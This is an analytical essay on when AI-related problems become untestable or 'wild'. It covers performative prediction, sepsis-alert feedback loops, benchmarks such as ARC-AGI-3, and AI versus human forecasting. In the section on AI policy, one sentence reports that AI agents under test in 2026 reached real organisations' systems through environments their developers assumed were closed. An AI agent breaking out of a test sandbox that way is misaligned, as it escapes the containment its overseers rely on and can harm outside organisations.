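People can sometimes make the question itself more exact. In *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024) review what would have to go well for AI to benefit society by 2050. Their list includes matching the goals of AI systems to human goals, dealing with economic disruption and governing the technology. They consider whether these problems are wicked, and conclude that there is hope for partial solutions to "suitably sharpened versions of the problems".

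Their history of AI includes an example of how sharpening can work. Researchers often compete on a fixed task and are scored on data they have ideally never seen. One such task, ImageNet, replaced the vague question of whether a computer can recognise what is in a picture with a count of correctly labelled photographs. Success on it helped popularise the neural networks behind modern AI. But Leech and colleagues note that researchers still dispute how well performance on such tidy datasets carries over to the real world.

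Sharpening a question is therefore a form of taming, with the same risk. A regulator could replace "Is AI well governed?" with "What share of developers report serious accidents within three days?" and get an exact answer. The figure would be useful, but it wouldn't cover accidents that nobody had noticed. The argument shows that a wicked problem can contain answerable questions, not that the original problem was never wicked. The modest wording about hope and partial solutions suggests that Leech and colleagues wouldn't make the stronger claim.

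### How far the criticism reaches unmodelled dynamics

The narrower claim, that some problems have dynamics no available model covers, avoids much of this criticism. It does not depend on a contrast between natural and social science, since a bridge can surprise engineers and a social scientist can predict how many borrowers will default in an ordinary year. It is also compatible with Banerjee and Duflo's success, because the lentil experiment is useful to another state only if parents there respond similarly. Arrhenius and Roussos acknowledge that extending trial results to a new population is difficult, and that difficulty is a case of distribution shift.

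Turnbull and Hoppe's political distance also explains little about the Challenger case. Agreement among everyone at Morton Thiokol and NASA would not have made the O-rings any warmer. Negotiation can settle what a group will do, but it can't establish how rubber behaves in the cold. Turnbull and Hoppe's four types allow for this, because one of them covers problems where people agree about values but knowledge is uncertain.

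The distinction is still vague, because a determined reader can always find something that matters and is changing. Rents and rules change every year, so on a loose reading no problem given to a housing model is tame. On a strict reading, a problem might count as wild only if the model were useless.

The council could narrow the gap by deciding in advance how large an error it can accept. Suppose the model gives each of 1,000 households still waiting for a flat a 20 per cent chance of becoming homeless within a year, which makes 200 cases. If the households' fortunes are independent, chance produces a standard deviation of

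√(1,000 × 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 13 cases.

A count of 190 or 212 would then be unremarkable. A count of 290 in the year after the government cut housing benefit would be about seven standard deviations too high, and officials could conclude that the model had missed something important. A run of accurate years would be weaker evidence that it had missed nothing important, for the same reason that 300 feedings did not make Russell's bird safe. The council would also have to choose how large an error to tolerate, and sensible officials might choose different limits.

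There are no past forecasts to check for the haulage company's decision about its depots, so a director who calls it wild has to give some other specific reason. If the director says "We have no model of how rivals will set their prices", colleagues can dispute that, perhaps by finding a country where driverless freight already competes. They would have no way to check a vaguer reason such as "The market is too complex to analyse".

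## How deploying an AI system can make a tame problem wild

The council can test its housing model against a year of records only if nobody acts on the forecasts in the meantime. Suppose the model gives 1,000 households a 20 per cent risk of losing their homes, and officials visit them all and keep 50 families housed. Then 150 households lose their homes that year instead of the expected 200, a shortfall of almost four standard deviations. Officials might rightly conclude that the model had left something out, since it took no account of the help that its own forecasts would prompt.

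Some writers therefore treat predicting an outcome and using the prediction as separate problems. In *Exploring the Nuances of Designing (with/for) Artificial Intelligence*, the design researchers Stoimenova and Price (2020) argue that machine learning solves tame problems, since finding patterns in data has clear rules and right answers, but that the solution is then used in a wicked environment. Their example is a project that looked for early signs of Parkinson's disease in the logs of the search engine Bing, such as tremors in cursor movements and searches about symptoms. The prediction has a right answer, because a person either has the disease or doesn't. But once people can take the test at home, somebody has to decide who tells them the result, what part doctors play and how to support the family.

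Most of these difficulties concern services and values, and a clinic could settle many of them before offering the test. Deployment makes a problem wild only if it changes what happens to people, or what is recorded about them, in ways that no available model covers.

### When people respond to the prediction

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that reliable economic forecasting was impossible, because a forecast published with authority would change the economy it described. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts the reply that Herbert Simon and, separately, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani made in 1954, that a forecast can come true even when people react to it. Suppose a candidate will win 30 per cent of the vote plus half of the share that pollsters forecast. If they forecast 40 per cent, the candidate gets 50, but if they forecast 60, the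 candidate gets 60. A forecast that comes true always exists if a small change in the forecast never causes a jump in the result, but the pollsters can't work it out without knowing how voters respond.

Traffic may well change abruptly in response to a small change in a forecast. Suppose drivers take a side road whenever an app puts the chance of a jam there below one half, and otherwise avoid it. A low forecast then guarantees a jam and a high one guarantees a clear road, so no forecast comes true. An app that bases each forecast on the previous day's traffic will alternate between predicting a jam and predicting a clear road indefinitely. A prediction is performative when it changes the outcome it predicts because people act on it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought this idea into machine learning, and the traffic example is a version of one in that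 paper.

Let *θ* stand for the settings of a model, such as the weight it gives to each fact about a patient. Standard theory assumes that the model's cases come from a fixed distribution *D*. Perdomo and colleagues replace this with *D*(*θ*), the distribution that results when people use model *θ*. If ℓ(*z*; *θ*) is the penalty for the model's error on a case *z*, its average penalty in use is

PR(*θ*) = E[ℓ(*z*; *θ*)], with *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*).

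Because *θ* appears twice, a developer can lower the average in two ways, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning and steering. A video platform can learn what its viewers like or push them towards videos whose watch times are easier to predict.

A model *θ*ₛ is performatively stable if no other model would do better on data drawn from *D*(*θ*ₛ), the data that its own use produces. Retraining it on that data would give the same model again, but that doesn't make it a good model. Suppose a bank predicts that 30 per cent of a group of borrowers will default, so it charges them high interest, and 30 per cent default. Only 10 per cent might have defaulted at a lower interest rate, but the bank can't tell that from its records. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers.

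### When retraining settles down

Developers usually deal with changing data by retraining the model on new records, deploying it again and repeating the process. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this converges on a single stable model if the penalty is a smooth, strongly curved function and

*ε* < *γ*/*β*.

Here *ε* measures how far the data can move when the model changes a little, *β* measures how much a change in the data can alter the slope of the penalty, and *γ* measures how sharply the penalty curves upwards from its lowest point. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most *εβ*/*γ*. If this ratio is 0.5, ten rounds leave less than a thousandth of the original distance. When people respond only weakly, the stable model is also close to the best one available. If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle on a stable model.

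The theorem also assumes that the same model always produces the same data. Loan applicants would break this assumption if they kept finding new ways to improve their scores. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank whose applicants could change some details, such as their number of credit lines, but not their age. The simulation used real credit records but a made-up rule for how applicants responded, so it can't show how real borrowers behave.

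Later work extends the result to stronger responses. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that part of the outcome does not depend on the model. Suppose people would watch one video for 4 minutes and another for 2 on their merits, and that each minute of predicted watch time adds 1.5 minutes of actual watching, because the platform promotes videos with high predictions. Starting from zero, the retrained predictions for the better video run 4, 10, 19 and upwards without limit. Now add a penalty for large predictions that halves each update:

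new prediction = (merit + 1.5 × old prediction) / 2.

The predictions settle at 8 minutes and 4 minutes, half the 16 and 8 minutes that people would actually watch. The prediction for the better video is still twice the other, which is the correct ratio.

Under Hardt's formulas, retraining can also converge on the wrong ranking when promotion works better for some videos than others. If each predicted minute adds half a minute for the better video but 1.5 minutes for the worse one, the same procedure settles at about 2.7 minutes for the better video and 4 for the worse. These results are mathematical, so their usefulness depends on whether real viewers respond roughly as assumed. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that when predictions strongly affect the data, a single stable model may not exist, or may be too hard to compute.

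The public's response to a system therefore makes a tame problem wild when the response is strong or keeps changing, and nobody has a model of it. If people respond mildly and in the same way each time, retraining can correct for the effect, and the problem can stay tame.

### When treatment changes the records

Suppose that 100 of a hospital's patients would fall seriously ill without early treatment. An alert flags 80 of them, so its sensitivity, the share of true cases it catches, is 80 per cent. Doctors treat all 80 and prevent the illness in half of them. The hospital then records only 60 serious illnesses, 40 of which the alert had flagged. Sensitivity calculated from these records is 40/60, or 67 per cent, so the alert may seem to have got worse, even though it helped doctors prevent 40 serious illnesses.

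A model retrained on these records underestimates how dangerous the warning signs are. Suppose the alert also flags 120 patients who would have stayed well. Of the 200 flagged patients, 80 would have fallen ill without treatment, a risk of 40 per cent. With treatment only 40 do, so the retrained model puts the risk at 20 per cent. That estimate is accurate for patients whom doctors will treat early, but misleading for deciding whom to treat.

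If the hospital sends an alert whenever the risk is above 30 per cent, the retrained model stops flagging these patients. Doctors no longer treat them early, 100 people fall ill, and the next round of retraining puts the risk back at 40 per cent. The alert goes on and off like the traffic app's forecast. If treatment prevented only one in ten of these illnesses, the recorded risk would be 36 per cent and the alert would stay on, so the problem is smaller when acting on a prediction has little effect on the outcome. Recording who received treatment helps only if the hospital can compare them with similar patients who did not.

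### When staff ignore the alert or rely on it

Doctors and nurses do not always follow an alert's recommendation, and their reactions also change the records. The table extends the example to cases where staff act on only half the alerts, or trust the alert so much that they watch patients it does not flag less closely and ten more of those patients fall ill.

| What staff do | Patients who fall ill | Of these, flagged | Measured sensitivity |
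|---|---|---|---|
| Take no notice of the alert | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Treat half the flagged patients | 80 | 60 | 75% |
| Treat every flagged patient | 60 | 40 | 67% |
| Treat every flagged patient and neglect the rest | 70 | 40 | 57% |

Measured sensitivity is highest when staff ignore every alert and no patients benefit. If staff stopped responding to half the alerts, 20 more patients would fall ill, but measured sensitivity would rise from 67 to 75 per cent and a manager might think the model had improved. These numbers are invented, and how staff respond will vary between hospitals and over time. A model trained on patients' blood tests and vital signs contains no information about those responses.

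### When many organisations use similar systems

A routing program may correctly predict that a side road will save a haulage company ten minutes. If every haulier in the region has a similar program, they all send their lorries down that road and the saving disappears. Each program may have been accurate when few firms had one, so a test at a single firm would not have revealed the problem.

Organizations that use the same AI system can also be exposed to the same fault at once, much as the banks' pools of home loans failed together. If 100 hospitals choose different alerts, a few may get a flawed one, but comparing them with the other hospitals may expose the flaw. That comparison isn't possible if all 100 buy the same flawed product.

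### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that 56 per cent of American hospitals and health systems use Epic Systems' patient-record software. Epic used data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015 to build a model that warns of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

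*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7 per cent of the hospitalisations. *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, explains that the researchers excluded scores that came after a clinician had already intervened, since a warning is of little use by then.

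They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. The review *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* also reports that the study found a sensitivity of 33 per cent, and that 12 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis. Together these figures imply that the model flagged nearly a fifth of all hospitalisations and still missed two thirds of the sepsis cases.

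According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic responded that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses because it reduces false positives. A higher threshold would reduce false positives, but it would also miss more sepsis cases, and it could not improve the AUC, which measures performance across all thresholds.

#### Suspected causes

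Later research suggests several reasons for the poor result. The model used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics usually already suspect an infection, so the model could look accurate by picking up their suspicion. Epic had also used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

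The model also worked less well at some hospitals than at others. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals, in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple health conditions were more common. Sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC in outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

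#### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients' data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions over 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version did better at every site, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

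False alarms remain a burden. With the threshold set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours. The study did not examine whether the alerts reduced deaths. Epic said that by August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, but more than 100 still used the old one.

The live alerts may have affected the records in the opposite direction from the patient example. In this study, a patient counted as having a suspected infection if a clinician ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. An alert that prompted those orders could therefore help create the recorded case of sepsis it had predicted, which would make the model look more accurate. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but they found that recorded sepsis had not become more common than in the past, and the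 hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version. This is somewhat reassuring, but if the past records come from years with the old alerts, they can't show how much sepsis doctors would have recorded without alerts. The team would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, did run the new version silently before deciding whether to use it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.89 across 198,494 visits in 2024, under the same general definition of sepsis. No clinician saw the scores, so the scores could not have influenced any orders. The comparison with the other four systems is rough because the hospitals differ, but it suggests that feedback from alerts does not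 explain most of the accuracy at those systems. The AUC fell to 0.75 when the team kept only predictions made before the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors often use when they suspect sepsis.

#### Wildness or poor validation?

The first version seems to have failed mostly because it was poorly validated. None of the suspected causes depends on people reacting to the alerts. Hospitals could have found the problem by testing the model on their own patients, with a clinically meaningful definition of sepsis, before they relied on it. The differences between hospitals were a form of distribution shift, and the second version's results suggest that an available model could handle much of it. Epic changed the type of model, the definition of sepsis and the training at once, so it's hard to say which change helped most.

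Better validation won't remove all of the difficulty. Dutta and colleagues counted 5,832 cases of sepsis under one accepted definition and 2,366 under another, in the same set of visits. They found no decline in accuracy over almost six months, but their trial was silent, so it couldn't detect a decline that begins when nurses start to see the alerts. To find out whether deployment itself makes sepsis prediction wild, researchers could run a model silently at twenty hospitals for a year, then switch on the alerts at ten chosen at random and track accuracy, orders and deaths at all twenty.

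### Policy on AI as an uncertain decision

A hospital can at least measure how well one sepsis alert works. A government deciding how public services should use AI faces a much less definite problem, which Nordström (2021), in *AI under great uncertainty*, calls a decision under "great uncertainty". In such a decision, people may not know what could happen, what their options are or where the problem begins and ends. She gives three reasons for placing AI policy in this group:

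1. "AI" has no agreed definition, so policymakers don't know exactly what they are deciding about.
2. Nobody can foresee everything that will follow from putting even a narrow system into use.
3. The technology changes faster than rules do, and governments depend on what private developers choose to do next.

Her first reason is the weakest. She notes the legal scholar John Danaher's point that governments already regulate energy and medicine, which are also vague terms. A health ministry can write rules for sepsis alerts without defining AI. For her second reason, she cites the argument that nobody can be sure an application is safe without testing it in every possible context. That is also true of most medicines and bridges, but AI adds a complication because a test may not stay isolated from the outside world. In 2026, AI agents under test reached real organisations' systems through environments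 that their developers had assumed were closed.

Nordström concludes that more information will not reduce the uncertainty, and that waiting for it may do harm. This is too strong as a general rule, because the sepsis studies gave hospitals a good deal of information they needed. She is more convincing about broad policies. A government could not learn from any number of sepsis studies how automated decisions will change what citizens expect from a hospital or a court in twenty years. Elsewhere she accepts that some of the uncertainty may diminish with time.

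She recommends paying attention to how people frame the decision. Calling a system an "AI solution", for instance, implies that there is a problem and that the system will solve it. She also suggests spreading the decision over time. A government could postpone it, make a provisional choice and review it later, or divide it into a planned sequence of smaller choices, as in staged deployment. She sees a drawback in leaving a decision open, since people may not commit to a policy they expect to change. A hospital that might drop its sepsis alert next year, for example, has less reason to train its nurses to use it well.

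## How AI systems and people compare on familiar and unfamiliar problems

If a hospital switches off an alert or a government postpones a policy on AI, a person usually has to make the decisions in the meantime. Showing that AI systems do worse on unfamiliar problems therefore helps little in choosing between them and people, because people may do worse on those problems too. Suppose a program is right about 85 per cent of a hospital's familiar cases and 65 per cent of its unfamiliar ones, while the doctors are right about 75 and 60 per cent. The program's accuracy falls by 20 points and the doctors' by only 15, but the program is still the better choice for both kinds of case. If the doctors were right about 70 per cent of the unfamiliar cases, the hospital should leave those cases to them.

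A full comparison needs four figures, covering how AI systems and people each perform on familiar and unfamiliar problems. Most studies supply only one or two of them, usually for AI and people on one kind of problem, or for AI alone on both.

### Clinical and statistical judgement

Psychologists began comparing people with formulas decades before modern AI. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and formulas predicted the same things, such as whether a prisoner would offend again after release. The formulas did at least as well as the clinicians in nearly all of them. William Grove and colleagues (2000) later collected 136 studies of this kind from medicine and psychology. Formulas were clearly more accurate in 63 studies, clinicians were clearly more accurate in 8, and the two were about equal in 65. On average the formulas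 were about 10 per cent more accurate, and experienced clinicians did no better against them than beginners did.

Most of these were familiar problems, because researchers had built each formula from earlier cases of the same kind. Meehl himself described an exception, in which a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, as he nearly always does, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the injury should ignore the prediction, because the formula doesn't account for broken legs.

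People see too many broken legs. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reported in 1989 that clinicians who are free to override a formula spoil more of its predictions than they correct. Suppose a formula answers yes or no in 1,000 cases and is right in 800, and that 20 of its errors are true broken legs. A clinician who reverses only those 20 raises the total to 820. But if she also reverses 100 ordinary cases, about 80 of which the formula had right, she corrects about 20 and spoils about 80, and the total falls to about 760. People can therefore do better than a formula on unfamiliar cases and still do worse overall, because they mistake ordinary cases for unfamiliar ones.

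Philip Tetlock's research on political experts suggests that the human advantage is often small. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. They typically gave probabilities that something would stay the same, increase or decrease. On average they were roughly as accurate as random guessing, and less accurate than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Specialists did little better in their own field than well-informed outsiders.

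Tetlock and Barbara Mellers later found a small group of people who did much better, whom they called superforecasters. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 paper by Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters were as good at telling 300 days ahead which events would happen as ordinary forecasters were at 60 days. The result of any comparison with AI therefore depends on which people it is compared with. A board that would otherwise rely on its chairman should compare the program with the chairman, unless it is willing to hire superforecasters.

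### The Fragile Families Challenge

Sunstein's claim about individual lives draws on the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest often cited as evidence that machine learning fails on difficult social problems. Matthew Salganik and colleagues (2020) gave 160 teams nearly 13,000 variables on 4,242 American families, collected between a child's birth and age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. They saw the outcomes for half the families, and the organisers used most of the rest for the final scores.

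Those scores were values of *R*², which compares a team's squared errors with those of someone who predicts the average for every family:

*R*² = 1 − (sum of the team's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from predicting the average).

A perfect set of predictions scores 1, and predicting the average scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes.

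These poor scores are not evidence of how models handle unfamiliar problems, because the families with held-back outcomes came from the same study, in the same years, as the families the teams learned from. The models failed either because the variables contained too little information about what would happen to a particular child or because the teams could not extract it. The contest also had no teachers or social workers predicting the same outcomes, so it provides only one of the four figures, and only for methods from 2017.

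### Messy software tasks

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, looked more directly at what makes a task hard for AI. They timed skilled professionals on software and machine-learning tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. They scored about a hundred of the tasks for "messiness", adding one point for each of 16 features the task had, such as a novel situation, an environment that changed during the task, or a need to coordinate with others in real time.

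On most of these tasks, each extra point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than the task's length would predict. The average messiness score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Extending this trend from 3.2 to 12, the middle of that range, would lower the success rate by about 71 percentage points, but this figure is a guess because 12 is far outside the data.

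The analysis compares AI with people indirectly, by using the time people took as the measure of a task's length. Of two tasks that take people equally long, the models fail more often at the messier one. The times come only from people who succeeded, so the analysis would not show whether people also gave up more often on messy tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people half an hour are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes, although difficulty rises steadily with length on either side of that range. Human time is therefore an uneven measure of difficulty for AI, and correcting for length differently could change the estimated effect of messiness.

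AI systems did worse on messier tasks, but their progress on those tasks showed no sign of levelling off. Among tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 on both the messier and the tidier half.

A smaller experiment in the same paper shows how much familiarity helps people. METR's staff fixed problems in their own software, and hired programmers who had never seen the code took 5 to 18 times as long to make some of the same fixes. One task, adding simple comments to ten files, took a member of staff five minutes and an outsider 93, and the AI models of the time failed it in all of about 30 attempts. Five problems are too few for firm conclusions, but the models' results were roughly what one would expect from the outsiders' times. An organisation may therefore make a different choice when comparing an AI system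 with its own experienced staff than when comparing it with a consultant.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small computer games designed to be unfamiliar to everyone. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of coloured cells and has a handful of actions, but nobody explains the rules or says how to win. The designers avoided words, numbers and resemblances to existing games. To check for novelty, they took pairs of games and compared the length of one program that would solve both with the length of two separate programs. They counted the games as too alike if the joint program was less than half as long.

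Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only games that at least two of them finished. The claim that people can solve 100 per cent of the games means this, and not that any one person solved them all. A system's score on a level is

min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²,

where *a* is the number of actions it used and *h* is the number used by a fairly efficient person. A system that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels score nothing.

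When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that a model OpenAI released in September scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another, on the same games. A harness is the software that shows a model each screen and passes on its moves. With the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and condenses histories that grow too long for the model to take in.

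This kind of memory makes a large difference. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that an earlier OpenAI model scored 7.8 per cent when the official harness discarded its reasoning after every action, and 38.3 per cent when OpenAI switched on two settings that kept it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the new model scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard harness.

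The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because each gets the same treatment. The higher score seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the human testers did not forget their reasoning after each move. The Decoder reports that François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, responded to OpenAI's results by saying that settings are acceptable if every customer can use them and the developer did not build them for the test. Whichever score is used, an AI system can now work out the rules of many games it has never seen by trying things and revising its ideas. This is evidence against Felin and Holweg's prediction that AI systems can only process the data they already have.

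The benchmark is weaker evidence about wild problems. Its games resemble Dorner's Moro in that the player does not know the rules and the programmer does, but they are much easier. Nothing changes until the player acts, every move gets an immediate response, and there is a definite way to win. Because the designers threw out games that people found too hard, the benchmark can show AI catching up with people but contains no problems that neither can solve.

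The games may also have become more familiar to AI developers. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2 per cent in July, after the format of the games was public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, the model improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. In one game built from common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before its first move. In another that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. This comparison comes close to measuring the effect of familiarity directly, but it covers very few games and includes no human players.

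What counts as familiar can also differ between people and machines. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes an experiment in which researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are rather small. The total is 190 whatever their size, yet all the models tested did substantially worse on problems with such additions. Those models are now old, and newer ones may not make this mistake. But the experiment shows why people can't reliably tell whether a case is ordinary for a machine by whether it looks ordinary to them.

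### Forecasts of real events

Forecasting contests are the best current comparison between AI systems and skilled people, because both answer questions about events that have not happened yet. One contest, ForecastBench, generates "dataset" questions automatically from sources such as share prices and economic statistics, and takes "market" questions from websites where people bet on or predict events. Epoch AI explains that the scores build on the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If an event happens, someone who gave it a 70 per cent chance has an error of 0.3² = 0.09, and someone who gave it 50 per cent has an error of 0.25.

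In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. If this system were exactly as accurate as superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41 per cent of the time, so the result is consistent with equal accuracy but doesn't prove it.

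AI did better against people on the routine questions. Seventeen systems ranked above superforecasters on a preliminary list of dataset questions, but on market questions, which more often concern one-off events, Cassi's was the first publicly named system to do so. We would expect this if AI's advantage shrinks as problems become less familiar, but the evidence is limited. According to *The copier line*, the superforecasters' record rests on 521 dataset questions but only 57 market questions. If individual questions vary equally, the average of 57 is about three times as uncertain as the average of 521.

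Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison itself. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest, but some of its objections are good. Superforecasters normally work in teams and update their predictions often, but in this case they made them in 2024, mostly alone. The Forecasting Research Institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare those predictions with AI systems' answers to different questions two years later. The Institute accepts that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and plans a new round with superforecasters this autumn.

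The more important objection for wild problems is that AI systems may be copying market prices. Good Judgment cites an earlier Institute finding that the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. A system that repeats market prices will look accurate as long as the bettors are, but the haulage company has no betting market on driverless freight in its region. Nobody has established how much today's leading systems copy market prices.

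In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one superforecaster remarks that with enough evaluations, some system will beat the human score by luck. If 20 systems slightly weaker than the human forecasters each had an independent 5 per cent chance of beating that score, the probability that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

Contests run by the forecasting website Metaculus avoid the frozen human record, and AI's position in them has changed quickly. *AI forecasting in 2026* compares teams of the best bots with teams of professional forecasters, using scores that are negative when the bots did worse. The bots scored −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024 and −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) still had its professionals ahead and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. On 5 September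 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, and other AI systems came second and fifth.

The questions in the Cup included the price of oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond the passengers of one ship. Hindustan Times points out that the people who enter are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and that the contest covers only four months. A forecaster at the AI company Mantic thinks human judgement is still better than AI for forecasts years ahead, but competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to check.

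#### When base rates mislead

Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, offers a plausible explanation for the improvement. People often rely on judgement because proper research would take too long. An AI system can do in half an hour what would take the forecaster a week, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and can base almost every step on how often similar things have happened before. Those past frequencies are much less useful when the process behind the events has changed.

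Progress in AI is a useful test because something new has been driving it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated this progress every year. It counts among their failures a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical questions, within the year. Some experts regard the errors as one large piece of bad luck, since different AI abilities tend to improve together. Others suspect that the usual method of starting from a historical frequency fails in this field. If they are right, AI progress is a wild problem that both people and AI systems have failed to forecast well.

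Decisions also depend on conditional questions, such as whether the depots would be profitable if regulators allowed driverless lorries. About a year before the article appeared, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones. The experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters, although new measurements will take some months. Causal questions are harder still, because if regulators allow the lorries only when demand is already strong, their permission will predict success without causing it. The Institute is studying causal questions with a computer strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes, which they can't do with a freight market.

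#### Crowdfunded ventures

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), a business study, comes closer to the kind of choice an investor makes. It used 30 technology and other projects that were then raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, so no model could have known the results. Each language model compared every project with every other one, in both orders, and predicted which would raise more, for a total of 870 comparisons. Experienced managers made the same kind of comparison, and three investors with business degrees ranked all the projects without using technology.

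The language models were much more accurate than either group. Felin and Sako might have expected the opposite, given their example of Airbnb. But a campaign's appeal may depend on features it shares with thousands of earlier campaigns, and its result is known within weeks. Raising money from a crowd is also different from building a lasting business. The study is good evidence that people don't automatically do better when a case is new and information is limited, though three investors are a very small sample.

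### Open-ended research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) left much more to the AI system in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* than the contests described so far did. They took the central questions of two unpublished research papers and gave each to an AI agent, a system that can use software and carry out many steps by itself. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect distribution shift in a model that works on tables of data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing power and web access. The people who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

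They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed almost every technical fault themselves, which nearly all of the project's collaborators had expected them to be unable to do. Their first ideas also resembled those of the original researchers. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped them too soon. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals of distribution shift and, when those failed, concluded that none would work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

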